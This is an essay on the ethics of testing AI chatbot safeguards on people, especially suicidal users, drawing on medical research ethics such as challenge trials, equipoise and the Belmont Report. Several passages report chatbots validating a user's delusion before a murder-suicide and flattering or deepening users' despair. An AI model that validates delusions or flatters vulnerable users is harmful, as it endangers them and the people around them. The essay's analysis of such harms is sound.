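# The ethics of testing AI safeguards on people

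## Why testing a safeguard can put people at risk

A safeguard is a feature of an AI system, such as a filter, a limit on repetitive content or a special response to users in crisis, that is meant to prevent or reduce a harm. Developers can test many safeguards without putting anyone in danger, but some can be tested convincingly only on people who may suffer the harm. Such tests raise ethical questions about who may be exposed to that risk, what they must know beforehand, and how valuable the knowledge gained must be to justify it. People in medicine have debated these questions for decades, and most of the vocabulary comes from that field.

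Suppose a company runs a chatbot that gives suicidal users the number of a crisis line. Its staff have written a new response in which the chatbot gives the number, then asks what is stopping the user from calling and tries to answer that worry. Nobody at the company knows whether this helps, does nothing or drives people away. The change could affect many people. In October 2025, Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reported an estimate by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that 0.15% of its users express suicidal intent in a given week. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so that is over 1.2 million people. By February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* put the number of weekly users above 900 million.

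It is easy to guess wrong about what people need when they turn to AI for mental health support. For *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. The more severe a person's condition, the less they wanted the chatbot to escalate to crisis services. One respondent in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who turned to AI during a mental health crisis, grew frustrated because the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline". The respondent never called, and went to sleep. These findings make it unsafe to assume that pressing people more to call is better, though neither shows that pressing them does harm, since people may benefit from advice they dislike.

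### Three ways to find out

The company can begin testing without users. Its staff can write messages as a suicidal person might, send them to the chatbot and grade the replies. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) did this with 17 public chatbots and 2,550 scripted conversations in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*. In every conversation, the chatbot recommended outside help. The scripted user then refused that help up to ten times. The least persistent chatbot kept recommending help through an average of 0.01 refusals, and the most persistent through 9.94. The chatbots asked what stood in the way in only 2% of the replies that urged the user to seek help, so the company's new response would be unusual.

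The study put nobody at risk and needed no ethics review. But a script can't show whether a person would pick up the phone, and Nepal and colleagues say that the best way to continue after a refusal remains untested. According to Varadarajan and colleagues, nobody has yet shown that any simulated evaluation predicts what happens to high-risk users. If a company tests a safeguard only in simulation, its first test on real people happens at launch and includes every user.

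The company can instead ask for volunteers. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of almost the same idea on the website of the Dutch national helpline. The researchers invited visitors who were taking a self-test for suicidal thoughts to join a study. Those who accepted read an information page and gave informed consent, which means agreeing freely while understanding what the study involves and what could go wrong. The researchers selected people with severe suicidal thoughts and little inclination to call, and a computer split them at random into two groups. One group of 610 people got a message tailored to their own reason for not calling. The other 612 were the control group, the people in an experiment who don't receive the new thing, and got the general advice already on the site. Because chance alone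 decides who gets the new message, a clear difference in what happens afterwards is probably due to the message.

A trial's endpoint is the outcome researchers measure to judge whether the safeguard worked. In the Dutch trial, it was a click on the link to the helpline. Among those who finished, 33.1% of the people with the tailored message clicked, compared with 35.7% of the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The tailored group did rate themselves as more likely to contact the helpline later. If the researchers had been free to choose their endpoint after seeing the results, they could have chosen that rating and announced a success. Researchers name the endpoint in advance to prevent this.

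A medical ethics committee had approved the Dutch trial. The US equivalent is an institutional review board (IRB), which must approve research on people before it starts. The great moral advantage of a trial like this is that the people who bear the risk have accepted it. But volunteers may not resemble everyone else. More than a third of the Dutch participants closed the page before the end, and Varadarajan and colleagues observe that chatbot trials tend to exclude the acutely ill.

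The company's remaining option is to give the new response to only some of its users and compare the results. Software firms do this routinely and call it an A/B test. In *The Ethics of Online Controlled Experiments (A/B Testing)*, Polonioli, Ghioni and colleagues (2023) explain that the firm picks a measure, such as clicks, randomly assigns users to the old or new version, and calculates the average difference. They add that companies do not have to meet the consent and IRB review standards that bind research institutions, though the law here is complicated.

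*Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) describes an A/B test of a crisis response on Koko, an app where strangers helped one another through distress. Koko randomly assigned 39,450 new users to two versions of the app. Software and human moderators identified 1,580 of them whose posts suggested a crisis, and all 1,580 saw a list of crisis services. The treatment version also included a question about how likely they were to use these services, and gave those who hesitated short answers to common fears, such as that a call would bring the police. Several hours later, 48.9% of the treatment group said they had used a service, compared with 39.8% of the control group.

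These users had accepted terms and conditions that allowed Koko to share their posts for research, but they had not agreed to this experiment. Harvard's IRB approved the analysis after the data had been collected. Koko recorded no ages, but the average user was 18 years old according to a separate 2017 survey.

The two trials differ in too many ways to conclude that the live test found an effect the volunteer trial missed. Koko's figures rest on what people reported, and only 41% of them answered the follow-up. The Dutch researchers recorded actual clicks, but only those made on the spot. Koko's test also included people who would have sought help anyway. Neither trial measured whether anyone came to harm.

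### Where the rules on consent and review come from

Consent and prior review became standard because researchers had abused people in studies without them. Nazi doctors experimented on concentration camp prisoners, and the Nuremberg trials produced a code for judging those doctors. In the Tuskegee study, American researchers observed untreated syphilis in poor, rural Black men and withheld effective treatment long after it became generally available. In 1979, a national commission responded with the Belmont Report, which sets out three principles (US Department of Health and Human Services, *Read the Belmont Report*). Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves and protecting those less able to do so, and it is the basis for informed consent. Beneficence means doing no harm, maximizing possible benefits and minimizing possible harms, which includes asking whether a study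 needs human subjects at all. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who receives its benefits.

These principles are hard to apply to the company's suicidal users. A person in crisis may struggle to weigh a consent form, which is a reason to exclude them from a study. But only a study that includes people in crisis can show whether the response works, and the commission allowed research on an already burdened group when the study bears directly on that group's condition.

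### Four kinds of risk

People who argue about such tests often speak of "exposing users to harm" as if it were one thing. It covers at least four.

The company may expose users to a new risk. Some who would have called the crisis line might find the extra questions intrusive and leave. Those users would have been safer if the company had done nothing.

Testing a safeguard may leave an existing risk in place. Users in the control group still get the number alone, with whatever failings it has. The test makes them no worse off than before, but they miss any improvement the safeguard brings. Withholding the safeguard is easiest to defend while experts do not know which version is better, a condition medical ethicists call equipoise.

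A test may withdraw a protection that people already have. For example, a company that wants to know whether showing a crisis number helps suicidal users might stop showing it to a random tenth of them. Those users would be less protected than before, and some may have been counting on the number.

Testing a safeguard may also endanger bystanders who never joined the study. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues recount the case of a man who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, after months of conversations in which ChatGPT appeared to validate his belief that she had poisoned him. This happened during ordinary use, but a trial that weakened a safeguard against delusions could endanger someone in the mother's position, and the user's consent would not cover that person.

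Medical research has the same problem. *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), by SACHRP, the committee that advises the US health secretary on human research protections, gives the example of people in HIV prevention trials who overestimate their protection, take more risks and so endanger their sexual partners. The United States eventually paid reparations to infected partners and children of men in the Tuskegee syphilis study. Even so, SACHRP found that federal rules barely addressed anticipated risks to outsiders, and advised IRBs to consider these risks whenever they exceed those of daily life. *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* notes that US standards set no specific limit on such risks and don't require consent from the people exposed to them. It cites the bioethicist Holly Fernandez Lynch, who finds this hard to reconcile with the idea that bystanders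 and participants matter equally. Other guidelines protect bystanders more strictly than participants.

### Does the difference matter morally?

Most people feel that it is worse to put someone in danger than to fail to rescue them. If they are right, a company needs a much stronger reason to impose a new risk than to leave an existing one in place. Philosophers disagree about whether they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes the best-known challenge, from James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones, who had planned to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Jones seems no better than Smith, and Rachels concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, agree. They think the company should simply add up the expected harm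 in each arm of its test.

Warren Quinn replies that the distinction between harming people and failing to help them affects how much it takes to justify an act, but does not settle how bad the act is when nothing justifies it. If others were allowed to harm a person whenever they stood to gain more than he would lose, he would have no real say over his own body. The right not to be harmed is therefore harder to override than the right to be helped. This explains why consent can do so much to make a new risk acceptable, since the volunteer is exercising that say. It also explains why leaving things as they were is no excuse by itself. The Tuskegee researchers did not give their subjects syphilis, but they had no justification for leaving it untreated.

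Philosophers disagree most about cases in which someone withdraws a protection. If a firefighter puts a net under a man who has jumped from a burning building, and the man's enemy takes it away, the enemy seems to kill him. But a doctor who unplugs one patient from a respirator to save five others seems only to let that patient die. Some philosophers count every removal of a barrier as doing harm, some count every one as allowing it, and others treat removals as a separate category. Jeff McMahan argues that a person who removes a protection merely allows the harm if he provided the protection himself and it either needs continuing effort from him or has not yet begun to work.

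By that test, a company that switches off its own safeguard would usually be allowing harm, since the safeguard runs on its computers and at its expense. This seems too lenient when the chatbot is itself the source of the danger. If a man is already in despair when he starts using the chatbot, the company didn't create the threat to him. But if the chatbot deepens his despair, the company has created a threat as well as the safeguard against it, and has a weaker claim that it is only providing help it may withdraw.

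The boundary between leaving a risk in place and withdrawing a protection can also shift with the wording. A holdout, an arrangement at issue in TikTok's experiment with its safeguards, is a control group that a company keeps on the old version after everyone else has received the new one. These users could be described as having lost a protection or as not having gained one. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed how much such descriptions sway people. Asked about a disease expected to kill 600 people, 72% of respondents preferred a plan that would save 200 for certain to a gamble with the same average result. When the researchers described the same plan as one under which 400 would die, 22% chose it. Frances Kamm answers that the right baseline is what would happen if the agent did not intervene, but this is hard to identify when a company operates the whole system.

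### The danger of not testing

Skipping the test is not safe either. The Belmont Report states that "even avoiding harm requires learning what is harmful". If the company releases its new response to everyone at once and the response drives people away, the harm reaches every suicidal user, and the company has no control group to help it notice. Comparing the months before and after the release cannot establish whether the new response caused any change, because the users, the news and the rest of the chatbot change as well.

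As a modest hypothetical, suppose a million suicidal users see the new response each week, and it leads one in a hundred to give up on a call they would otherwise have made. A test on 100,000 of them, half of whom see the new response, would lead 500 people to give up on that call. If the response launched untested, 10,000 people would give up on the call every week until someone discovered the problem.

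Companies and legislators already run this risk. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. All the chatbots that Nepal and colleagues examined made a referral, but in each of the five product lines where they could compare two versions, the newer one stopped pressing the referral sooner after the user refused. The audit could not show whether this was better or worse for the user. Another common safeguard ends the conversation once suicide comes up. Morrin and colleagues compare this to a psychotherapist walking out of the room when the talk gets difficult. They concede that evidence from therapy and crisis lines does not prove any chatbot rule harmful, and they want supervised experiments to compare the alternatives.

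Reminders that a chatbot is not human, which some policies now require, may also put people at risk. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes a February 2026 opinion paper arguing that the reminders could worsen distress in people who are already isolated. This claim is an argument, not a trial result, but it concerns the people the reminders are supposed to protect.

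Testing a safeguard that works can put people at risk because the control group goes without it. In Koko's test, 20.5% of the treatment group and 16.1% of the control group used a crisis service, counting those who never answered the follow-up as not having sought help. At that rate, about 35 more of the 805 people in the control group would have used one if they had received the new version. Koko could not have known this when it assigned people to the groups, and the Dutch helpline, working from much the same idea, found no such gain in immediate contact.

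## The standards for trials that expose volunteers to disease on purpose

Koko and the Dutch helpline offered distressed people something that might help them. In a challenge trial, researchers give healthy volunteers a disease to study it or to learn whether a vaccine or drug protects against it. Because these trials deliberately create a new risk, medicine's rules for them are a natural starting point for AI tests that would do the same.

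Researchers infect volunteers on purpose in challenge trials because waiting for people to fall ill is slow. Many of the several thousand participants in an ordinary vaccine trial are never exposed to the virus. In *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure*, Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith (2020) estimated that about 100 volunteers might be enough to show whether a COVID-19 vaccine worked, though a safety study of at least 3,000 vaccinated people would still have to follow.

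A challenge trial can also show that a vaccine makes a disease worse. *Proceedings of the inaugural symposium on dengue human challenge studies* (Kalimuddin, Waickman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which researchers gave volunteers an experimental dengue vaccine and later exposed them to a weakened form of the virus. The vaccinated volunteers still caught it, and had worse symptoms than the unvaccinated ones.

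### The British COVID-19 study, step by step

Imperial College London led the first challenge study of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, which began in March 2021. Eyal and colleagues had advised using a dose high enough to infect most unvaccinated people, since otherwise a trial has little to measure, but not so high that it would make them sicker than a natural infection would. The British team used an early strain and the smallest dose that a laboratory culture can measure, partly for safety, according to *Human SARS-CoV-2 challenge uncovers local and systemic response dynamics*.

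*Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study* (Trender, Hellyer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the team enrolled 36 healthy adults aged 18 to 30 with no history of infection or vaccination. Doctors screened their blood, lungs and hearts for anything that might make COVID-19 more dangerous to them.

The volunteers went into quarantine three days early and took cognitive tests as a baseline. Staff then put the virus into their nostrils. For at least the next 14 days, the volunteers stayed in hospital rooms with negative air pressure, which keeps the virus from drifting out. Staff measured the amount of virus twice a day and took temperatures at least four times a day. Six of the first volunteers also received the antiviral drug remdesivir as a precaution against severe illness. Nobody went home until their swabs had been free of virus on two consecutive days,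 and everyone came back for five check-ups over the following year.

Two volunteers had developed antibodies between screening and exposure, so the main results cover 34 people. Eighteen of them developed a sustained infection, of whom 17 had mild illness and one had no symptoms. Nobody needed extra oxygen or became seriously ill. Nearly all the infected volunteers lost their sense of smell, which returned or greatly improved within six months.

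The cognitive tests also showed that infected volunteers did worse than uninfected ones, above all on memory, and the gap was still there a year later. It averaged about 0.4 standard deviations, roughly the distance between an average person and someone at the 34th percentile. None of the volunteers had complained of cognitive problems, although the interviewers never asked about them directly. The result is tentative because the groups were tiny and volunteers were grouped by whether they became infected, not at random. Trender and colleagues call its clinical importance unclear. But they had expected any difference to disappear within the year, and a team that looked only for serious illness would have missed this one.

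Even a controlled dose can cause more illness than researchers expect. Researchers in Thailand exposed five volunteers to a weakened dengue virus that they expected to cause little more than a rash. Four of the five developed dengue symptoms, possibly because earlier exposure to related viruses had primed their immune systems. In Bangladesh, researchers gave the same strain to 192 adults in a vaccine trial, and none developed a dengue-like illness.

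### The eight criteria of the WHO working group

In 2020, before anyone had run a COVID-19 challenge study, a World Health Organization (WHO) working group set out the conditions for one. *Key criteria for the ethical acceptability of COVID-19 human challenge studies*, by Jamrozik, Littler and colleagues, lists eight criteria, and researchers must show that they meet all of them.

1. **Scientific justification.** The case for a study is strongest if its results matter to public health and no safer design could produce them as quickly. Researchers must also explain how results from healthy young adults would help to protect the old and the sick.

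2. **Risks and benefits.** Researchers must estimate both, in numbers where they can, for the volunteers, for society and for the volunteers' contacts. They must count the absolute risk of taking part and also the marginal risk, which is the amount the study adds to the danger a volunteer already faces. The first volunteers should receive the virus one at a time, each only when the previous person's infection is beginning to clear. Drug researchers adopted this precaution after a trial in which several volunteers received an experimental drug, TGN1412, at once and came to significant harm.

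3. **Consultation.** Researchers must discuss their plans with the public, outside experts and policy-makers, beginning before the study and continuing after it. They should include people who have volunteered or might.

4. **Coordination.** Researchers must register the study in advance, share its data quickly, including data on harm, and settle with regulators how they will use the results. The British study fell short here. Its registration went public only after the first volunteers had enrolled, partly because the team had been working out with the medicines regulator whether the study was a clinical trial. They concluded that it was not, since it tested no medicine.

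5. **Choice of site.** Early studies belong in centres that have run challenge trials before and can provide intensive care, long-term follow-up and full compensation for injury.

6. **Choice of participants.** Researchers should begin with the adults at lowest risk, such as healthy people aged 18 to 30. They must exclude anyone whose vulnerability would weaken their consent or add to their danger, including people whose mental health might suffer in isolation. They must also exclude people whose everyday risk of infection is high because of social injustice, since recruiting them would exploit a wrong already done to them.

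7. **Expert review.** A specialised independent committee should examine the study as well as the usual local one, ideally at national or international level. Britain's Health Research Authority used a specialist committee for this purpose.

8. **Informed consent.** Researchers should test whether volunteers have understood the risks, and ask for consent again when new information arrives and immediately before exposure. They should leave "virtually no doubt" that each volunteer understands and is free to refuse.

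WHO has since replaced this guidance with *Key criteria for the ethical acceptability of controlled human infection studies*, which covers public health emergencies in general. *Standard Operating Procedures*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, lists seven criteria from the 2025 version. Consultation and coordination are now a single criterion, and the others are much the same.

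### How much risk may a volunteer accept?

Jamrozik and colleagues used early estimates that about 1% of infected people aged 18 to 30 needed hospital care and about 0.03% died. At those rates, a trial that infected 100 people in this age group would lead to one hospital admission on average and have about a 3% chance of a death. Screening and close care should lower both risks but cannot eliminate them.

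Some argue that research needs a fixed ceiling on risk, no matter how valuable the study is or how freely the volunteers agree. Jamrozik and colleagues refer to acceptable upper limits of this sort but don't give a number. A ceiling is useful in practice because researchers tend to believe in their own studies, and volunteers face an immediate danger for a benefit that is only forecast.

The rival position is that the limit on risk should rise with the good a trial could do. Eyal and colleagues argue that consent can make a serious risk legitimate, as it does for volunteer firefighters and people who give a kidney to a relative. A firefighter may reasonably risk more to save ten people than to save one. By the same reasoning, a trial that could bring a vaccine to millions sooner may expose its volunteers to more risk than a trial of a cold remedy.

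Eyal and colleagues argue that their trial's net risk is low enough to stay under the limit, so they do not rely on raising it. Suppose a volunteer has a 60% chance of catching the virus anyway. If infection leaves her immune, infecting her on purpose adds only 40% of the 0.03% risk of death, which is 0.012%, or about 1 in 8,000. If she also gets better care in the trial than she would outside it, taking part might make her safer.

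That argument was much stronger in March 2020, when they published it, than a year later. By the time the British study began, the country was already vaccinating people, and a healthy 20-year-old who stayed out of the trial had a good chance of being vaccinated before catching the virus. Jamrozik and colleagues had in any case insisted that researchers keep the absolute risk low even when the marginal risk is small.

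Some critics object to challenge trials however the risks and benefits compare. *The First- and Second-Order Ethical Reasons Approach* (Battisti, Capulli and Picozzi, 2024) sets out their argument, which rests on nonmaleficence, the principle that doctors must not harm. Researchers who test a new drug on healthy people hope that nobody will be hurt, and any injury is a side effect, but in a challenge trial they expose volunteers to harm on purpose. Most of these critics would allow challenge trials only in emergencies, as a lesser evil, and would limit the risk even then.

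Battisti and colleagues reject the argument. They use Joel Feinberg's account of harm, on which a person is harmed only if his interests suffer. Someone who gives a kidney to a stranger loses some health, but if helping others is central to his life, the gift serves his interests overall. The same may be true of a challenge volunteer. An opponent can reply that the donor would have preferred to help without the surgery, so the surgery still harmed him. Battisti and colleagues answer that he suffers no net harm if surgery was the only way to do what he wanted.

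They still see practical reasons to restrict challenge trials: proper consent is hard to obtain, the weaker party needs protection, and a disaster could make the public lose trust in science. Their argument also obliges researchers to design trials well. A volunteer who accepts illness to help others gets what he wanted only if researchers can learn something from the study, so a badly designed trial fails him even if he recovers completely. The argument is weakest for someone in a suicidal crisis, whose choices at that moment may not reflect his lasting interests.

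### Payment and people outside the trial

The British volunteers received up to £4,565 each, or about £270 per day of the minimum quarantine. The team based the sum on a standard research formula and the national living wage, and described it as compensation for time and inconvenience. Paying for time rather than risk is meant to avoid giving the people who most need money the strongest reason to join the most dangerous studies. Very low pay would also be unfair, because volunteers give up weeks of their lives for other people's benefit.

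Money also gives applicants a reason to hide whatever would disqualify them. A heart scan can detect some hidden heart problems, but screeners who ask about past suicide attempts learn only what applicants choose to tell them. A well-paid AI trial could therefore enroll people it meant to exclude.

On Quinn's account of harm, a volunteer has a say only over his own body, so researchers who endanger an outsider need a justification other than the volunteer's consent. They might ask the outsider's permission, or keep the risk as low as those people impose on each other every day, such as by driving. A large benefit to society is a weaker defence, since the outsider may get none of it and never agreed to the risk.

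Challenge researchers mostly deal with the risk to outsiders by removing it. They isolate volunteers until they are no longer infectious and give staff protective equipment. The Thai team chose a strain that multiplies poorly in the mosquitoes that spread dengue. But even with isolation, outsiders can be harmed if a trial uses scarce medical resources. Eyal and colleagues promised volunteers priority for scarce life-saving treatment, which is fair to the volunteers but could take a bed from another patient in an overwhelmed hospital. Jamrozik and colleagues therefore warn against running a trial at the peak of an epidemic if it would draw staff and equipment away from the public.

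### How exposure to an AI differs from exposure to a virus

A company could test a safeguard against delusions in the same way, by having volunteers talk to a chatbot that tends to agree with whatever they believe, half of them with the safeguard and half without. Some AI studies already resemble this design.

The company could use a single version of the chatbot, as a medical team uses a single strain. But a chatbot composes each reply in answer to what the user has written, so no two volunteers would get the same exposure. The company could count hours of conversation, but nobody knows how many hours do harm, or to whom. A volunteer's immune history can change the effect of a measured dose of dengue, and psychological history could matter at least as much in a chatbot trial.

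Exposing volunteers one at a time would be too slow for trials of AI safeguards. The effects of a respiratory virus appear within days, whereas the man in Morrin and colleagues' account had talked to ChatGPT for months before he killed his mother. If researchers had to watch each volunteer for three months before starting the next, a study the size of the British one would take nine years.

Healthy volunteers would also be less useful for testing a safeguard than for testing a vaccine. A vaccine that works in the young is worth trying in the old, and vaccinating the young can protect the old indirectly by reducing the spread of the disease. A safeguard that helps a contented user gives a suicidal user no such indirect protection, and a contented user may never say anything that would trigger it.

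An AI trial would be easier to control in two respects. Researchers can switch off a chatbot immediately, which they cannot do with a virus, and they can record the whole exposure and have someone read it as it happens. But switching off the chatbot would not remove a belief that the volunteer had already formed. The British team used a swab test to determine when a volunteer could safely go home. No such test exists for a delusion, so a quarantine would have no clear endpoint, and the volunteer's family could be at risk afterward.

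### Which criteria carry over to AI

The criteria for consultation, coordination and expert review apply almost unchanged to tests of AI safeguards, because they don't depend on biology. AI companies may dislike registering trials and sharing evidence of harm with their rivals, but the same criteria apply to vaccine makers, who also compete with each other.

The requirement of scientific justification also applies to tests of AI safeguards, where it is harder to meet. A company that runs a popular chatbot already has records of users who encountered its failures in ordinary use, and it can write scripts for simulated users at little cost. Before it deliberately exposes anyone to such failures, the company should have to show that it cannot answer its question from either source.

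Committees must still weigh risks and benefits, but for trials of AI safeguards they lack the figures. WHO's working group could start from known rates of hospital admission and death because so many people had already caught the virus. OpenAI's estimate of how many users express suicidal intent does not show how many of them the chatbot made worse. Without such a figure, a committee cannot tell whether a trial would stay under any given limit on risk.

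The calculation of net risk also needs a new rule that stops a company from citing the hazards of its own product as evidence that its trial is safe. A company might argue that the trial adds nothing to its volunteers' danger because they use the same chatbot at home, but the company is responsible for that danger. Jamrozik and colleagues similarly would not let researchers take advantage of a risk that comes from injustice.

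The rules on choosing participants need the most change. Jamrozik and colleagues allow higher-risk groups into later studies if the research is important for protecting those groups and lower-risk volunteers could not provide similar evidence. Researchers have done this with respiratory syncytial virus, infecting older adults after a study in younger ones. Medicine treats this as an exception, but it would have to become the normal route for testing mental health safeguards, with each step towards more vulnerable people depending on the results of the step before.

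Medicine permits challenge trials with diseases that have no specific cure, such as dengue and the common cold, because healthy volunteers under good care can be expected to recover. Suicide is irreversible, so researchers should not make anyone's despair worse to see whether a safeguard responds. They could instead recruit people who already have suicidal thoughts and offer some of them extra help, as the Dutch team did. Where researchers do expose people to a harmful chatbot, they could measure an early and reversible effect, such as growing confidence in a trivial false belief, and stop there. Vaccine researchers similarly measure the amount of virus in the throat instead of waiting for severe disease.

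Reducing the risk to volunteers also makes a trial's results less certain. Regulators at the dengue symposium would not let challenge trials replace large field trials, partly because weakened viruses and artificial infection differ from wild viruses and natural infection. A safeguard that stops people from believing trivial falsehoods might likewise fail against a delusion that has grown for months.

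If volunteers took part from home, the standard for sites would have to change to cover how quickly a clinician can reach them at any hour. Follow-up should last for months and repeat tests taken before the exposure, since the British volunteers did not report the change in their own memory.

Consent is harder to get right in AI trials than in medical ones. A volunteer who knows that a chatbot will flatter him may be on his guard, and the trial would then underestimate the danger. Medical trials avoid this problem because knowing about a virus doesn't stop it from infecting someone. Asking for consent again during the study, as WHO's working group recommends, may also fail, because a man who has come to believe that only the chatbot understands him will probably agree to continue. Someone outside the conversation, such as a clinician who reads the transcripts, needs the authority to end it.

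## When a comparison group may go without protection

Volunteers in a challenge trial accept a danger that the researchers create. In most medical trials the participants are already in danger because they are ill, and the difficult decision is whether to leave the control group without a treatment that might help them. Researchers usually justify doing so by equipoise, or uncertainty about which arm of the trial is better, but ethicists disagree about whose uncertainty counts and how great it has to be.

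### From one doctor's doubt to a divided profession

The law professor Charles Fried brought the term "equipoise" into research ethics in 1974. According to *Equipoise* (London, 2020), Fried began with the doctor's duty to do everything possible for the patient in front of him. The doctor may therefore let chance pick the treatment only if he personally thinks the options are equally good after weighting each benefit and harm by its probability. If two drugs each have a 75% chance of helping, but one helps more when it works, he has to prescribe that one.

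Hardly any trial could meet this standard. Doctors usually propose a trial because they already suspect that the new treatment works. Even if they start out undecided, the early results will lead them to favor one treatment. Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, points out that the first pair of patients adds as much to the statistical evidence as the last pair, so a researcher who must stop when the evidence favors one treatment would have to stop almost at once. London adds that Fried's rule most readily allows useless trials. If doctors already have good evidence that two treatments are equal, they can start a trial and run it to the end, but they will only confirm what they knew.

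Freedman argued that the uncertainty needed to justify a trial is the profession's rather than the individual doctor's. Under what he called clinical equipoise, a trial may begin if experts disagree about which treatment is better, or would disagree once they heard about the new one. A researcher who is convinced that the new drug is better, and would even want it for her own family, may still run the trial as long as she recognises that competent colleagues prefer the old one. Freedman's reason is that a medical licence certifies a grasp of shared, tested knowledge and not a talent for guessing, so a doctor has no duty to act on a hunch her colleagues don't share.

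He also required researchers to design the trial so that a successful result could be expected to settle the disagreement, a condition people quote less often. A trial too small or too artificial to change anyone's practice does not meet it, even if the doubt behind the trial is honest. This is a problem for technology companies that test safeguards on their users and keep the results to themselves, because a result that outside experts never see cannot settle a dispute among them.

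### Trials of public programmes

Economists and software engineers don't have patients, so a doctor's duty of care can't explain why they should respect equipoise. MacKay (2018) takes up this problem in *The Ethics of Public Policy RCTs*, using a randomised controlled trial (RCT) in New York as a case. The city's Homebase programme helped households at risk of homelessness with rent arrears, legal referrals and the like. In 2010 a research firm working for the city randomly assigned 208 applicant households to receive this help and 207 to go without. Critics said that the programme was known to work and that nobody should be refused it for the sake of an experiment.

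MacKay bases the duty on the government's obligations to its residents. His principle of policy equipoise applies to trials of policies that serve justice, such as housing or health care. A government may run or authorise such a trial only if each arm is better than the best proven policy the government could fairly afford, or if there is reasonable dispute about whether that arm is better. This benchmark is what the government ought to provide, which may be more than it does provide.

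Whether Homebase passed depends on two questions that MacKay leaves open. The first is how good the earlier evidence was. More than 90% of the households that Homebase had helped stayed out of shelters for a year, but many might have done so without help. The second is whether a shortage of money justified refusing some households. The programme was already turning away about 1,500 eligible households a year, and the trial did not increase that number. If the city could not afford to help everyone, it had to choose somehow, and a lottery is a fair way to choose. But this defence fails if the city was short of money only because it had divided its budget unjustly.

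A company can rarely justify leaving a comparison group unprotected by saying that the safeguard is scarce. Once its engineers have written a filter, giving it to another million users costs little. Scarcity is real only for safeguards that rely on people's work, such as having clinicians read flagged conversations.

MacKay acknowledges that his argument doesn't cover private companies, because it rests on what governments owe. London argues more broadly that research, whoever conducts it, must not undermine anyone's standing as the equal of the people it is meant to serve. If illness or some other hazard threatens a participant's basic interests, the researchers must give that person care at least as good as what "a reasonable minority of experts" would consider best. This version suits AI companies better than the others because the care owed depends on what is at stake for the participant.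 A suicidal user would be owed the same care whether the experimenter was a doctor or an engineer, which seems right.

### The objection that research is not treatment

Some bioethicists think the idea of clinical equipoise is a mistake. Miller and Brody (2007), in *Clinical Equipoise and the Incoherence of Research Ethics*, argue that it conflates two principles. The first, which is widely accepted, is that a trial needs a question whose answer is unknown and worth knowing. The second, that no participant may receive a treatment known to be inferior, doesn't follow from the first. For example, researchers may not know whether a new antidepressant beats a placebo, while knowing that existing antidepressants do.

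They also deny that a trial can resemble ordinary care. Randomised blinded trials require doctors to assign treatments by chance and to give them without knowing which is which, and no good doctor would do either in ordinary care. If researchers had a doctor's duty to each participant, such trials would be wrong even when both treatments were excellent.

In Miller and Brody's best example, researchers want to scan the brains of depressed people who are not in treatment, and ask them to stay untreated for six weeks. Leading defenders of equipoise could allow this if the risk is small enough for the knowledge gained, because scanning is not a treatment. They would forbid a six-week trial in which some of those people took a placebo, although the risk from going untreated is the same. Miller and Brody would judge both studies the same way, by whether the knowledge justifies the risk and whether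 the researchers are exploiting anyone. To decide, they would consider whether the question is valuable, the design is sound, and participants are selected fairly and give their consent.

Defenders of randomisation reply that chance already decides much of ordinary medicine. London notes that when doctors are split between two treatments, the one a patient gets may depend on who is on call that night. Randomising such patients takes nothing from them, and it produces knowledge that leaving the choice to the hospital rota does not. In *Is the concept of clinical equipoise still relevant to research?*, Hey, London and colleagues add that in equipoise every arm of a trial is consistent with competent care, so a patient can join without fear of being worse off.

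That answers the coin toss but not the example of the scans. London concedes most of the point about the scans, and concludes that defenders of equipoise should stop basing it on the doctor's role. His own version can also explain why challenge trials are acceptable, although a strict duty to each participant's health would forbid them. Healthy volunteers have no illness for researchers to leave untreated, but a suicidal chatbot user is in danger before the test begins, so London's rule applies in full.

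The two camps disagree less about AI safeguards than their language suggests. Miller and Brody would let researchers withhold a safeguard that works, but only from people who have agreed to it and only if the risk is not excessive. Neither condition holds when a company secretly removes an effective crisis response from some of its users. The camps disagree about withholding safeguards from consenting adults when the possible harm is mild, as in a trial that gives a placebo to people with hay fever. Miller and Brody have the better case here, since an adult may reasonably accept a few weeks of minor annoyance to help others.

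### What the Declaration of Helsinki permits

In the mid-1990s, researchers in several poor countries tested cheaper ways of preventing pregnant women from passing HIV to their babies. Doctors in rich countries already had a proven regimen of the drug AZT, but some women in the trials received a placebo. Angell (1997), in *The Ethics of Clinical Research in the Third World*, was among those who condemned the trials. Defenders of the trials answered that these women would not have received AZT outside the trials either. Medicine's main international code takes a position between these two views.

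The 2024 revision of the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki requires researchers to test a new intervention against the best proven one, with two exceptions. They may use a placebo or no treatment if no proven intervention exists. They may also do so if, for compelling scientific reasons, the trial could not otherwise show whether the intervention works or is safe, as long as going without the best proven intervention does not put anyone at additional risk of serious or irreversible harm. Researchers must take extreme care not to abuse this second exception.

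The exception would cover a placebo for hay fever, and perhaps a month without a limit on repetitive videos for healthy adults, but not leaving suicidal people without an effective crisis response. The Declaration is a professional code for medical research and doesn't govern a software company's A/B tests, but the company doesn't need medical training to apply its limit on serious and irreversible harm.

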